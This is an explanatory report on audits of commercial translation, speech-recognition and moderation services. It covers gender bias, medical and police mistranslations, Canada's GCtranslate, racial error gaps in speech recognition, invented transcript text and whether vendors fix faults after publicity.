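MuST-SHE has a limitation too, because it gives no credit to a service that avoids marking gender. Between 20 and 31 percent of the listed words never appeared in the output in either the masculine or the feminine form, and for verbs the share was close to half. Often the output contained a good alternative. For "what I brought", for example, the human translator used an Italian verb form that shows the speaker is a woman, while DeepL produced *cosa ho portato*, which doesn't show the speaker's gender.

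The default to the masculine also appears in single words. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) reports that Google Translate gave a masculine form to 91 of 157 genderless English words and a feminine form to 32. According to *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation*, translations by Bing, DeepL and Google from five languages also made the writers sound older and more male than the original texts did.

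### Have the services improved?

Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, adapted 288 WinoMT sentences into German and had six systems translate them into seven languages. The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate, SYSTRAN, DeepL and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The task should be easier from German than from English, because German nouns for people usually show gender. Yet Google Translate translated *die Managerin*, which can only mean a female manager, into Spanish as *el gerente*, a male manager.

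GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy in every language, from 55 percent in Russian to 96 percent in Spanish. Google scored 43 percent in Russian and 67 percent in Spanish, and DeepL scored 42 and 83 percent.

The alignment tool handled German sentence structure poorly, so the program often couldn't determine a gender and counted the sentence as wrong. When Kappl recalculated the scores without such sentences, Google's accuracy in Ukrainian rose from 47 to 66 percent, and Microsoft overtook Amazon in Russian. Neither method is ideal, because the first counts the program's failures as translation errors and the second drops sentences that may be unusually hard. GPT-4o-mini came first with both methods, so its lead is more believable than the smaller differences between the other systems.

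Oddly, GPT-4o-mini did 15.5 points better in Russian on unstereotypical roles than on stereotypical ones. Kappl suggests that OpenAI has less Russian data because it bars users in Russia, but does not test this. Chance may also have contributed, since each half of the comparison had only 121 sentences.

SYSTRAN scored 46 percent in Spanish in 2019 and 94 percent in Kappl's test, but these scores aren't evidence of progress because they measure different tasks. The 2019 sentences were in English, where the service had to infer the doctor's gender from a pronoun, while Kappl's were in German, where the noun usually gives it.

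Two studies tested Google Translate on Hungarian with the same sentence pattern. "She" made up 37 percent of the gendered pronouns in the 2018 study and 21 percent in the 2020 study. At least part of this drop comes from differences in the lists of jobs, rather than from the service getting worse after Google announced its remedy. For the 2020 study, Farkas and Németh removed Hungarian titles that reveal the worker's gender, such as those ending in *-nő* ("woman"). In the 2018 study, Prates and colleagues give *ápolónő* as their word for "nurse", for which "she" is a correct translation. The 2018 study also used the API, while the 2020 study used document translation.

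No two of these studies used similar enough sentences, languages and methods to show a trend. All of them predate December 2025, when Google introduced Gemini for text translation. Someone could rerun the TED sentences through the same APIs and compare the results with those from November 2022, although newer models may have been trained on the test set, which is public.

### What happens to "they" and newer pronouns?

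Most of these tests divide people into men and women. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handle pronouns other than "he" and "she", including "they" and *neopronouns*, newer forms such as *xe* and *ey* that some non-binary people use. They filled 20 sentence templates with eight sets of pronouns to make 164 English sentences. They then translated these into Danish, Farsi (which DeepL did not offer), French, German and Italian, producing about 2,300 translations.

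Native speakers judged whether each translation was grammatical, whether it kept the meaning and what had happened to the pronoun. A program that sorts words into masculine and feminine would have been little use for these judgments. Second annotators agreed with the first reasonably well, with scores of 0.73 for German and 0.69 for Italian, where 1 is perfect agreement.

When a service translated "they" with an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral 65 percent of the time. But only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. The services copied *xe* and *ey* unchanged in about 58 percent of cases, which sometimes changed the meaning. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a kind of ring. When the services did translate these pronouns, 56 percent of the results were gendered and would probably misgender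 the person.

The pronoun sometimes caused errors elsewhere in the translation. For the worst-affected category, the share of translations that kept the meaning was 47 percentage points lower than for "he" and "she". When the judges disregarded the pronoun, the largest drop was still 13 points.

A smaller test covered translation from Danish into English. Danish has a gender-neutral pronoun, *hen*, and "they" is an obvious English match. When the services used an existing English pronoun for *hen*, they never chose "they". They translated *hen* as "he" about 72 percent of the time. These results come from only 16 sentences with *hen*, each translated by all three services.

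People differ on what counts as a good translation of a pronoun. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed fewer than 50 people, whom they reached mostly through LGBTQIA+ groups. The most popular choice was a pronoun in the target language that matched the person's identity, but many preferred to avoid pronouns or keep the original one. The researchers recommend that services let users choose. They ran their test of Google's translations in Google Sheets and found that the results differed from those on Google's website.

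### What do the errors cost users?

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much trouble a wrong gender causes, which accuracy scores don't show. In the study, 88 people corrected the output of Google Translate, the only service tested. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. The English texts came mainly from Wikipedia biographies, with some from TED talks, and were translated into Italian, Spanish and German.

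The participants edited some translations to describe a woman and others to describe a man, and nobody edited the same translation twice. In each of six experiments, the researchers collected a feminine and a masculine version of 250 sentences. Editing all 250 took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine ones. Participants had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine. They made about 3.2 times as many edits for women, although the paper's summary says four times.

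The gap in editing time between feminine and masculine versions was smallest when the English stated the person's gender, with the feminine versions taking 36 percent longer. When the English left gender open, the gap was much larger. Translators needed 2 hours 12 minutes for the feminine German versions and 30 minutes for the masculine ones, because Google's default to masculine forms left less to correct. Students took 2 hours 8 minutes and 29 minutes. They corrected little except gendered words, so their times are probably the best measure of the extra time spent correcting gender.

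This approach uses as its baseline that women and men should need equal effort to correct a translation. When the system chooses the masculine, a woman who translates her own CV has more to correct than a man does. The masculine isn't a mistake if the English leaves gender open, and labour statistics might support it, but it's hard to see why the number of men in her profession should make her extra work fair.

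Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what the editing would cost. Under one common pricing scheme, translators earn more per word when a text needs more editing. Editing the machine translation of about 5,600 English words would then cost €202.63 for feminine Italian and €177.30 for masculine Italian, a difference of 14 percent. This difference depends heavily on where the price bands fall. The higher rate starts at an edit score of 10, and the feminine texts scored 10.9, so slightly less editing would have removed it. Under a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

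The researchers also checked whether an automatic measure of bias could predict the extra effort. For each sentence, they compared the gap between its feminine and masculine BLEU scores with the gap in editing effort. The correlation was −0.19 for the number of edits and −0.18 for time, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlations for COMET were even weaker. An auditor can use such metrics to detect a gap between men and women, but not to estimate how much work it causes.

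Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, so the extra work per page would be smaller in most ordinary text. But the participants knew which gender to produce and could read the translation. A user who can't read Italian wouldn't notice that her translated biography described a man, so she would spend no time correcting it.

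## What is known about errors in medical, legal and government use?

Clinicians have measured how often commercial services mistranslate medical texts, and the error rate depends heavily on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports errors that could affect a patient's care in 7 percent of the Spanish passages tested and 92 percent of the Somali ones. Nobody appears to have published comparable rates for police, court or asylum work, where the evidence consists of individual incidents. Canada's federal government has built its own translation tool, and journalists have obtained internal documents about it. Google has no duty to release documents of that kind.

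### Early tests of Google Translate

Most of the medical studies use discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home about their diagnosis, medicines and when to come back. Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but many have no quick source of written translations. Many staff therefore paste discharge instructions into Google Translate, as Taira, Kreger and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021).

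Early results were mixed. In 2010 Khanna and colleagues found Google Translate relatively accurate for patient education material in Spanish, the only language they assessed. In 2014 Patil and Davies found it only 57 percent accurate on medical phrases. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016) tested sentences in Spanish and Chinese. Google's translation of "Stop smoking" got full marks in both languages, but its scores fell as the English got harder, and some of its Chinese translations could have delayed a patient's care. A professional translator did not do significantly better than Google in Spanish, and one of the professional's sentences could also have had a bad effect on patients.

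Accuracy figures for Spanish and Chinese from after Google switched to neural networks in 2016 are well above 57 percent. Khoong and colleagues, whose 2019 study used professional translators as judges, rated 92 percent of the Spanish and 81 percent of the Chinese translations accurate. They considered 2 percent of the Spanish and 8 percent of the Chinese potentially harmful.

Taira and colleagues then used Google Translate to translate 20 common emergency-department instructions into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, explained in English what each translation meant. A translation counted as accurate if the explanation kept the intent of the original. Accuracy was 94 percent for Spanish, 90 for Tagalog, 82.5 for Korean, 82 for Chinese, 77.5 for Vietnamese, 67.5 for Farsi and 55 for Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian, so the true figure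 could plausibly lie between 38 and 71 percent.

Some errors were absurd. The Armenian version of one instruction told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. A Chinese version told them to stop taking soybean instead of Coumadin, a blood thinner. The text in the first Farsi worksheet ran from left to right, which made it illegible. A test that scored only the model's sentences would not have detected this fault.

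### How does a service compare with professional translators?

Martos and colleagues compared machine translation with professional human translation. They took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families between May 2023 and May 2024, removed identifying details and divided the texts into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure translation service each translated everything into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. Two other professional translators per language then scored the translations without knowing which were done by machine, and the same person always scored both versions of a text.

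The judges graded the severity of errors from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 meant that an error would harm the patient, 2 that it would impair care and 3 that it would delay care. The researchers called all three "clinically impactful". One such error turned advice to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into advice to check the test tube. Another translation left out an instruction to take rescue medication.

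The table shows how many texts contained at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, Azure | Sections, professionals | Whole instructions, Azure | Whole instructions, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

A family takes home a whole set of instructions, so the last two columns are closer to what a patient experiences. In Spanish, Azure and the professionals each made serious errors in ten sections, but Azure's were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' over four. With only 34 sets, that difference could easily be due to chance.

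The researchers also tested whether Azure was *non-inferior*, meaning worse by less than a set amount, here 0.2 points on a five-point scale. To pass, the entire margin of error around the difference had to be below 0.2. In Spanish, Azure passed on severity, where the difference was 0.03 points (margin of error −0.09 to 0.14). It also passed on adequacy (roughly, accuracy and completeness), narrowly failed on preserving meaning and was clearly worse on fluency. It failed on every measure in the other three languages.

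The professionals' error rates are surprisingly high. The judges found an error that could affect care in 59 percent of professionally translated Chinese instructions, so either hospitals are buying worse translations than they realise or the judges were strict. The gap between Azure and the professionals is therefore more informative than Azure's rate alone. That gap is 79 percentage points for sections in Somali and zero for those in Spanish. The judges may sometimes have recognised the machine translations by their awkward style, which could have widened the gap, but this is unlikely to explain most of the Somali result.

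The hospital also tried to improve Azure by supplying 1,917 of its own translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small blind comparison, only the Vietnamese improved, so the study used a customised model for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other languages. Microsoft did not offer customisation for Somali, the language the standard model translated worst.

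These rates apply to unedited output. American rules require a human to review machine translations of critical medical texts, so the table gives an idea of how much a reviewer would have to correct. For Somali, that would be nearly every section.

Martos and colleagues' figure of 52 percent for Chinese isn't evidence that machine translation has got worse since Khoong and colleagues reported 8 percent in 2019. The earlier study counted sentences, while Martos and colleagues counted longer sections. If 8 percent of sentences contained a harmful error, and errors fell at random, about 28 percent of four-sentence sections would contain at least one. The two studies also used different services, texts and definitions of harm.

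### Do language models make fewer dangerous errors?

The Seattle hospital considered a large language model from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service but chose the dedicated translation model. Its language staff preferred the dedicated model after trying two sets of instructions per language, and its computing staff worried that a language model would invent text. Two other comparisons provide weak evidence in favor of large language models.

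In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. They wrote four sets of discharge instructions of 65 to 109 words, based on real ones, and had each tool translate them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language scored the translations. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference between tools was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

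The judges found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT-4's. It is unclear from the paper whether the two tools made five such errors each or five in total. The judges reviewed only 12 translations by ChatGPT-4, so its true rate of harmful translations could still be as high as about one in five. They also counted some unexplained acronyms as harmful, though an unexplained acronym could confuse a patient just as much in the English original.

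The review *Beyond translation* (2026) reports the other comparison, by Kong and colleagues (2025). GPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, GPT-4 was accurate for about 89 percent of sentences and Google Translate for about 80 percent, and up to 6 percent of instruction sets had potentially harmful errors.

A language model also did well in Spanish in a study that tested no competing system. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) reports a pilot in which interpreters reviewed translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They flagged one case, because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions. This result adds little to the comparison between language models and dedicated translation models, since Azure's dedicated model had already come close to professional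 quality in Spanish.

On this evidence, language models may do better in languages that older systems handle badly, but nobody has tested this at the scale of the Seattle study. Wu and colleagues ran their translations in September 2024, and none of the Google results in these studies come from the newer Gemini-based model.

It is also not entirely clear why Spanish does so well. Martos and colleagues point to the amount of translated text available for training and to how similar a language's grammar is to English. A shortage of text could explain the Somali result, but Chinese and Russian have enormous written records and still trailed Spanish. Results for Vietnamese differ between studies. Azure made clinically impactful errors in 41 percent of Vietnamese sections, while Wu and colleagues' judge found no harmful error in Vietnamese from any of the three tools. Different texts and stricter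 judges could explain much of that difference, so a hospital can't safely apply a language's error rate from one study to another service.

### What do police and asylum incidents prove?

Courts have documented some mistranslations in police work because defendants challenged the evidence. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, an interpreter's blog post (rpstranslations, 2026), recounts two American cases, including *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*. In that case, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate in September 2017 to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" The output was *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to asking permission to look for the car. The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018 a federal court excluded the evidence because the driver had not given clear, voluntary consent.

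Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?" This is weak evidence of an error in the original translation, because the second translation can introduce its own. A professional interpreter's testimony that the Spanish did not adequately convey the trooper's question is better evidence.

In the second case, a Pennsylvania trooper and a driver communicated in December 2018 by passing a phone back and forth and speaking into Google Translate. The app failed to translate some of the driver's long answers, and its translation of another included the words "the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in the patrol car but didn't use them. An appeal court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in December 2021. The app had to recognise speech before translating it, so garbled output alone can't show which step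 failed.

The same post describes an arrest in the West Bank in October 2017. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation rendered the caption in Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. Facebook apologised for the error.

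An incident like this proves that a particular failure can happen. It can also show how a mistranslation led to a decision and then to harm, which none of the hospital studies show. In the Facebook case, the translation misled the police, but the arrest also happened because they didn't ask an Arabic speaker.

Incidents can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many roadside conversations through Google Translate went well, or how many went badly without anyone noticing. The cases that reach court are also unusual. If a driver misunderstands the question but has nothing illegal in the car, a judge will probably never examine the translation. A ruling that someone did not consent is also not a finding about Google Translate's general accuracy. An error from 2017 may no longer occur, though anyone can check by entering the Kansas trooper's question into the current service.

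There is even less evidence about asylum. BetaKit mentions mistranslated refugee and asylum claims in the United States, but only in passing. An official who compares a mistranslated statement with a later interview could mistake the discrepancy for a lie. Researchers could test standard police questions much as Taira and colleagues tested 20 hospital phrases. Asylum statements would be harder to test because they are long, personal and normally confidential.

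### What has Canada's own tool revealed?

Canada's Translation Bureau, which employs about 1,300 people, translates documents for the federal government. In *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) described an internal presentation from December 2024 that their news organisation, The Logic, had obtained through an access-to-information request. Demand for the bureau's services fell by 17 percent in 2023–24, even though the government produced more text. The bureau concluded that public servants were using other tools, including free websites that could send government data to servers abroad.

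The presentation also included images of mistranslations. One sign, apparently from a security checkpoint, told English readers to put keys and phones "in a bin" and French readers to put them *dans une poubelle*, in the garbage. A road sign that told cyclists to ride in single file used *fichier*, which means a file of documents. Reevely and Hemmadi don't say which tool, if any, produced these translations, so the examples illustrate the bureau's worries but aren't evidence of a fault in a particular service.

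The bureau trained its own tool on its archive of translations and began a trial in June 2025. In September the tool, by then called GCtranslate, went to six departments and agencies, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). They included the finance department and the federal police, according to a repost of the release. The wider rollout began on 30 April 2026 and will continue until March 2027. By June 2026 public servants had used the tool to translate more than 300 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

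Under the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* (2026), institutions that have GCtranslate should use it by default for routine internal AI translation. A professional translator must review high-impact translations, such as those for ministers or the public. The notice strongly recommends, but does not require, review of all other translations. The government will reassess the policy within two years.

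Staff may receive weaker advice than the central rule. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a notice to employees, only "strongly recommended" consulting the bureau about high-visibility texts or texts in which an error could affect safety. The notice is dated one day before the central policy page. Employees can use the tool to request a translator's advice or revision, which usually takes one business day.

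This safeguard depends on the bureau having enough translators. In 2025 their union told Reevely and Hemmadi that the bureau planned to shrink its staff by a quarter through attrition, and that requests to check AI output were adding to translators' work. In October 2026 a federal union opposed cuts at the bureau (The Canadian Press, *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*, 2026). The translators' union has jobs to protect, but its claim about workload is plausible because the tool translated 60 million words in its first three months.

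*The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes*, published by the technology site MobileSyrup on 3 November 2026, reported "a ton of translating errors" in GCtranslate's first six months. A large number of errors isn't surprising at a volume of 300 million words, where even one error in every 10,000 words would mean 30,000 errors. To judge the tool's quality, an outsider would need to know how many words were checked, how they were chosen and how severe the errors were. The government's June release says that translators assess the quality of the output, but it gives no scores.

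GCtranslate is publicly owned, so journalists can request the bureau's documents and may be able to obtain its quality assessments. But the tool's homepage is available only on the government network, so an independent researcher can't simply run a challenge set through it. With Google Translate, anyone can type in a sentence, but nobody can use an access-to-information request to make Google release an internal presentation.

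The documents may not stay as accessible as they are now. In 2026 the federal government proposed narrowing the Access to Information Act. Global News' *Watchdog rejects idea of narrowing information law* reports that the information commissioner, Caroline Maynard, called this a move in the wrong direction.

### From an error to harm

The hospital studies cover only part of what people translate. Taira and colleagues used single instructions, and Wu and colleagues wrote their texts for the study. The Seattle team used real documents, but 27 of the 34 came entirely from templates, and the team excluded anything shorter than 75 words. A doctor in a hurry may instead paste in two lines with a typing error and an unexplained abbreviation. These studies also tested translation out of English, so they don't show what happens when a patient describes symptoms in Somali and a nurse reads the English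 translation.

The judges also had an advantage over patients because they could understand English. Taira and colleagues came closest to testing what a reader would understand, but their volunteers had lived in the United States for more than 23 years on average, and the researchers warn that recent immigrants might understand less. A strange translation may also be safer than a plausible one. Someone who reads "anti-tank missile" will probably ask for help, but someone told to avoid soybean instead of Coumadin might keep taking the drug. If the translation omits an instruction, the patient may have no reason to suspect it.

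Severity ratings are predictions about harm, and none of these studies followed patients after they went home. The effect of a bad translation also depends on what the patient would have received instead. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Professional translations commonly take several days, according to Martos and colleagues, so a family leaving hospital at night may have to choose between a machine translation and instructions in English.

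Taira and colleagues recommend a third option for instructions specific to one patient. Staff would give the patient the English text, an interpreter would explain it by phone, and the patient would repeat the instructions back. None of these studies compared the health of patients who received that help with that of patients who received a machine translation.

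## What have audits of speech recognition and moderation found, and do companies respond?

Commercial speech recognisers have made nearly twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans, and commercial moderation services often flag harmless posts because they mention gay, Jewish or Muslim people. Vendors sometimes fix these faults after outsiders publish them. The best evidence of such fixes comes from facial analysis, and there is very little for translation.

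### Why did speech recognisers mishear Black speakers?

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed. The 73 Black speakers came from Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers took 2,141 passages from each group, 19.8 hours in all, and matched the two sets for age, gender and passage length.

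They scored each machine transcript by its *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the human transcript. If someone says "and my mother was a nurse" and the machine writes "and my brother was nurse", one of the six words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 33 percent.

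The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with error rates of 27 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45 and 23 percent. These averages understate the practical difference if transcripts with error rates above 50 percent are useless, because 23 percent of the Black speakers' passages exceeded that rate, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers' passages.

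Speech recognisers of that period typically had an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to come next. The researchers couldn't inspect the vendors' language models, so they used three public ones instead. All three predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers', which suggests that grammar and vocabulary weren't the main problem. The researchers then collected 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words. Apple's error rate on these was 28 percent for Black speakers and 12 percent for white speakers, and Google's was 17 and 11 percent. Since the words were identical, the difference probably came from pronunciation and rhythm.

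The Black speakers all lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so regional accents could account for part of the gap. The results from Rochester suggest that dialect matters more. Black speakers there used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 20 percent, close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, where speakers used about four times as many of these features, the median error rate was 38 percent.

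### Have the gaps closed?

The 2020 study's data and code are public, but nobody appears to have rerun its recordings through the same five services. Later studies used other speakers and tasks, so they can show that gaps persist but not how much those gaps have shrunk.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the regional problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM in 2022 and found average error rates of 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. IBM's system showed no gap, with an error rate of 21 percent for both groups. But each group had only four people, who read single words inside the phrase "write ___ today".

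A larger study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), collected transcripts from six commercial services in October 2023, using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. They were also higher for African American speakers than for white speakers after the researchers adjusted for aphasia, age, background noise and other factors.

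Newer systems also fail on short phrases where one word matters a great deal. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on American street names and found an average error rate of 44 percent. The researchers estimated that these mistakes would send speakers twice as far off course if their main language wasn't English.

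Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined whether accent gaps had narrowed across 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared error rates for mainstream American or southern British English with those for the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Most of these systems are open models rather than commercial services, and the recordings include no African American English, so the study doesn't directly update the 2020 result.

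It does suggest why larger models haven't solved the problem. The developers of these systems reported 61 evaluations on English speech, only 12 of which considered accents at all. A developer who tests mostly on mainstream American English will notice when a new model gets worse at it, but may miss a decline for other speakers.

### When does a recogniser invent text?

Speech recognisers sometimes write sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented text in transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. They ran 13,140 recorded passages from people with and without aphasia through its API twice in spring 2023. The invented text usually changed between runs, while the transcription of real speech stayed much the same, so a program could flag suspicious transcripts for people to check.

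About 1.4 percent of the transcripts contained invented text, and 38 percent of those included something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. When one speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". The rate was 1.7 percent for people with aphasia and 1.2 percent for other speakers, probably because people with aphasia pause more. The true rates may be higher, since the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

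Koenecke and colleagues also tested services from five other companies on the 187 passages for which Whisper had invented text. None of the five invented any, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen the passages because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other services.

Other systems do invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four recognisers from other developers wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of clips that contained only noise. The paper promotes a competing system, which wrote text for 4.5 percent of them, and its authors chose the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version of Whisper wrote text for 40 percent of clips without speech. These rates are far above the earlier figure of 1.4 percent because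 most of the recordings behind that figure were of people talking.

### What do moderation services get wrong?

A moderation service scores a text for categories such as hate or insult, and the customer decides which scores are high enough to act on. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed how such scores can penalise a dialect. They found that people had tended to rate African American English as more toxic in several widely used collections of labelled posts. Classifiers the researchers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English.

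Those classifiers were not commercial products. The paper's best-known evidence about Perspective, the comment-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, consists of a few paired phrases. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score below 10 percent, while "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English, scored above 90 percent. The pairs show that the fault existed but not how often it affected real comments.

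In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation APIs with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows how often each service flagged harmless texts and missed hateful ones in two of the study's four datasets. Civil Comments mostly contains openly hostile language, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and indirect hate.

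| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, Civil Comments | Harmless texts flagged, SBIC | Hateful texts missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed more hate when writers expressed it indirectly. Google Natural Language flagged at least half of the harmless texts in both datasets. In a third dataset, ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

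Hartmann and colleagues also ran paired tests that replaced a word for a majority group with one for a minority. Swapping in "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 misclassified texts to identify the causes. Between 1 and 7 percent of the false alarms, depending on the service, involved dialect. The problem that Sap and colleagues described had not disappeared by 2024, but these percentages don't show how often the services wrongly flag African American English.

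The paper reports that OpenAI missed 33 percent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its accuracy and false-alarm figures for the same data imply a miss rate of about 54 percent. The discrepancy matters because the paper ranks OpenAI among the better services.

### Why was this easier than auditing translation?

Auditors of speech recognition can compare a machine's output with a human transcript, in which most words have only one correct spelling. Recordings without speech are even easier to check because the correct transcript is empty. A moderation service returns a numeric score, so an auditor can change one word in a text and measure the effect even if the service's decision stays the same.

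Unlike a speech transcript, a translation has no single right answer, except in narrow tests such as those of gender. Speech auditors can reuse their transcripts to test each new model a vendor releases, but when a translation service rewords a medical instruction, a bilingual judge may have to assess the new version from scratch.

Audit results can depend on what counts as a correct transcript. Before scoring, auditors decide whether to delete "um", half-finished words and repeated phrases. Mei and colleagues found that this choice could reverse a ranking. On speech from people with aphasia, Whisper did better than Amazon with little clean-up but worse with extensive clean-up. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the most extensive clean-up, though a speech therapist might want every repetition.

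Labels for hate speech are even more open to dispute. Hartmann and colleagues judged that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses they examined weren't hateful. Translation is harder to audit than speech recognition or moderation, but auditors of all three have to decide what counts as an error.

### Does publicity lead to repair?

The best-known evidence comes from an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies before publication.

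In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for their follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit, 2017 tests | Follow-up, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

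All three named companies had released new versions that performed better. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits outside scrutiny with making such systems fairer. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have been 45 percent that year and fallen to 31 without any publicity, or it might not have changed. Five companies is also a very small sample, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose at random which ones to name.

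Still, publicity is the most likely explanation for much of the improvement. Within months, the named companies had improved most for the group that the audit highlighted. General technical progress should have helped Amazon and Kairos too, but their error rates were still about as high as those in the first audit. Amazon disputed the follow-up's findings but, according to *Saving Face* (2020), released an updated product after they came out.

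A company can also respond by withdrawing a feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes how outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter stopped using the software for most image previews.

The record for speech recognition is less clear. In spring 2023, 312 of Whisper's 374 transcripts of 187 problem passages contained invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the passages that December, only 12 still produced it, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The researchers attribute the drop to an update in late November 2023, before their paper was published and almost a year before Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press investigation of the problem. Someone who compared Whisper before and after the publicity could easily credit the audit with a repair that OpenAI had already made.

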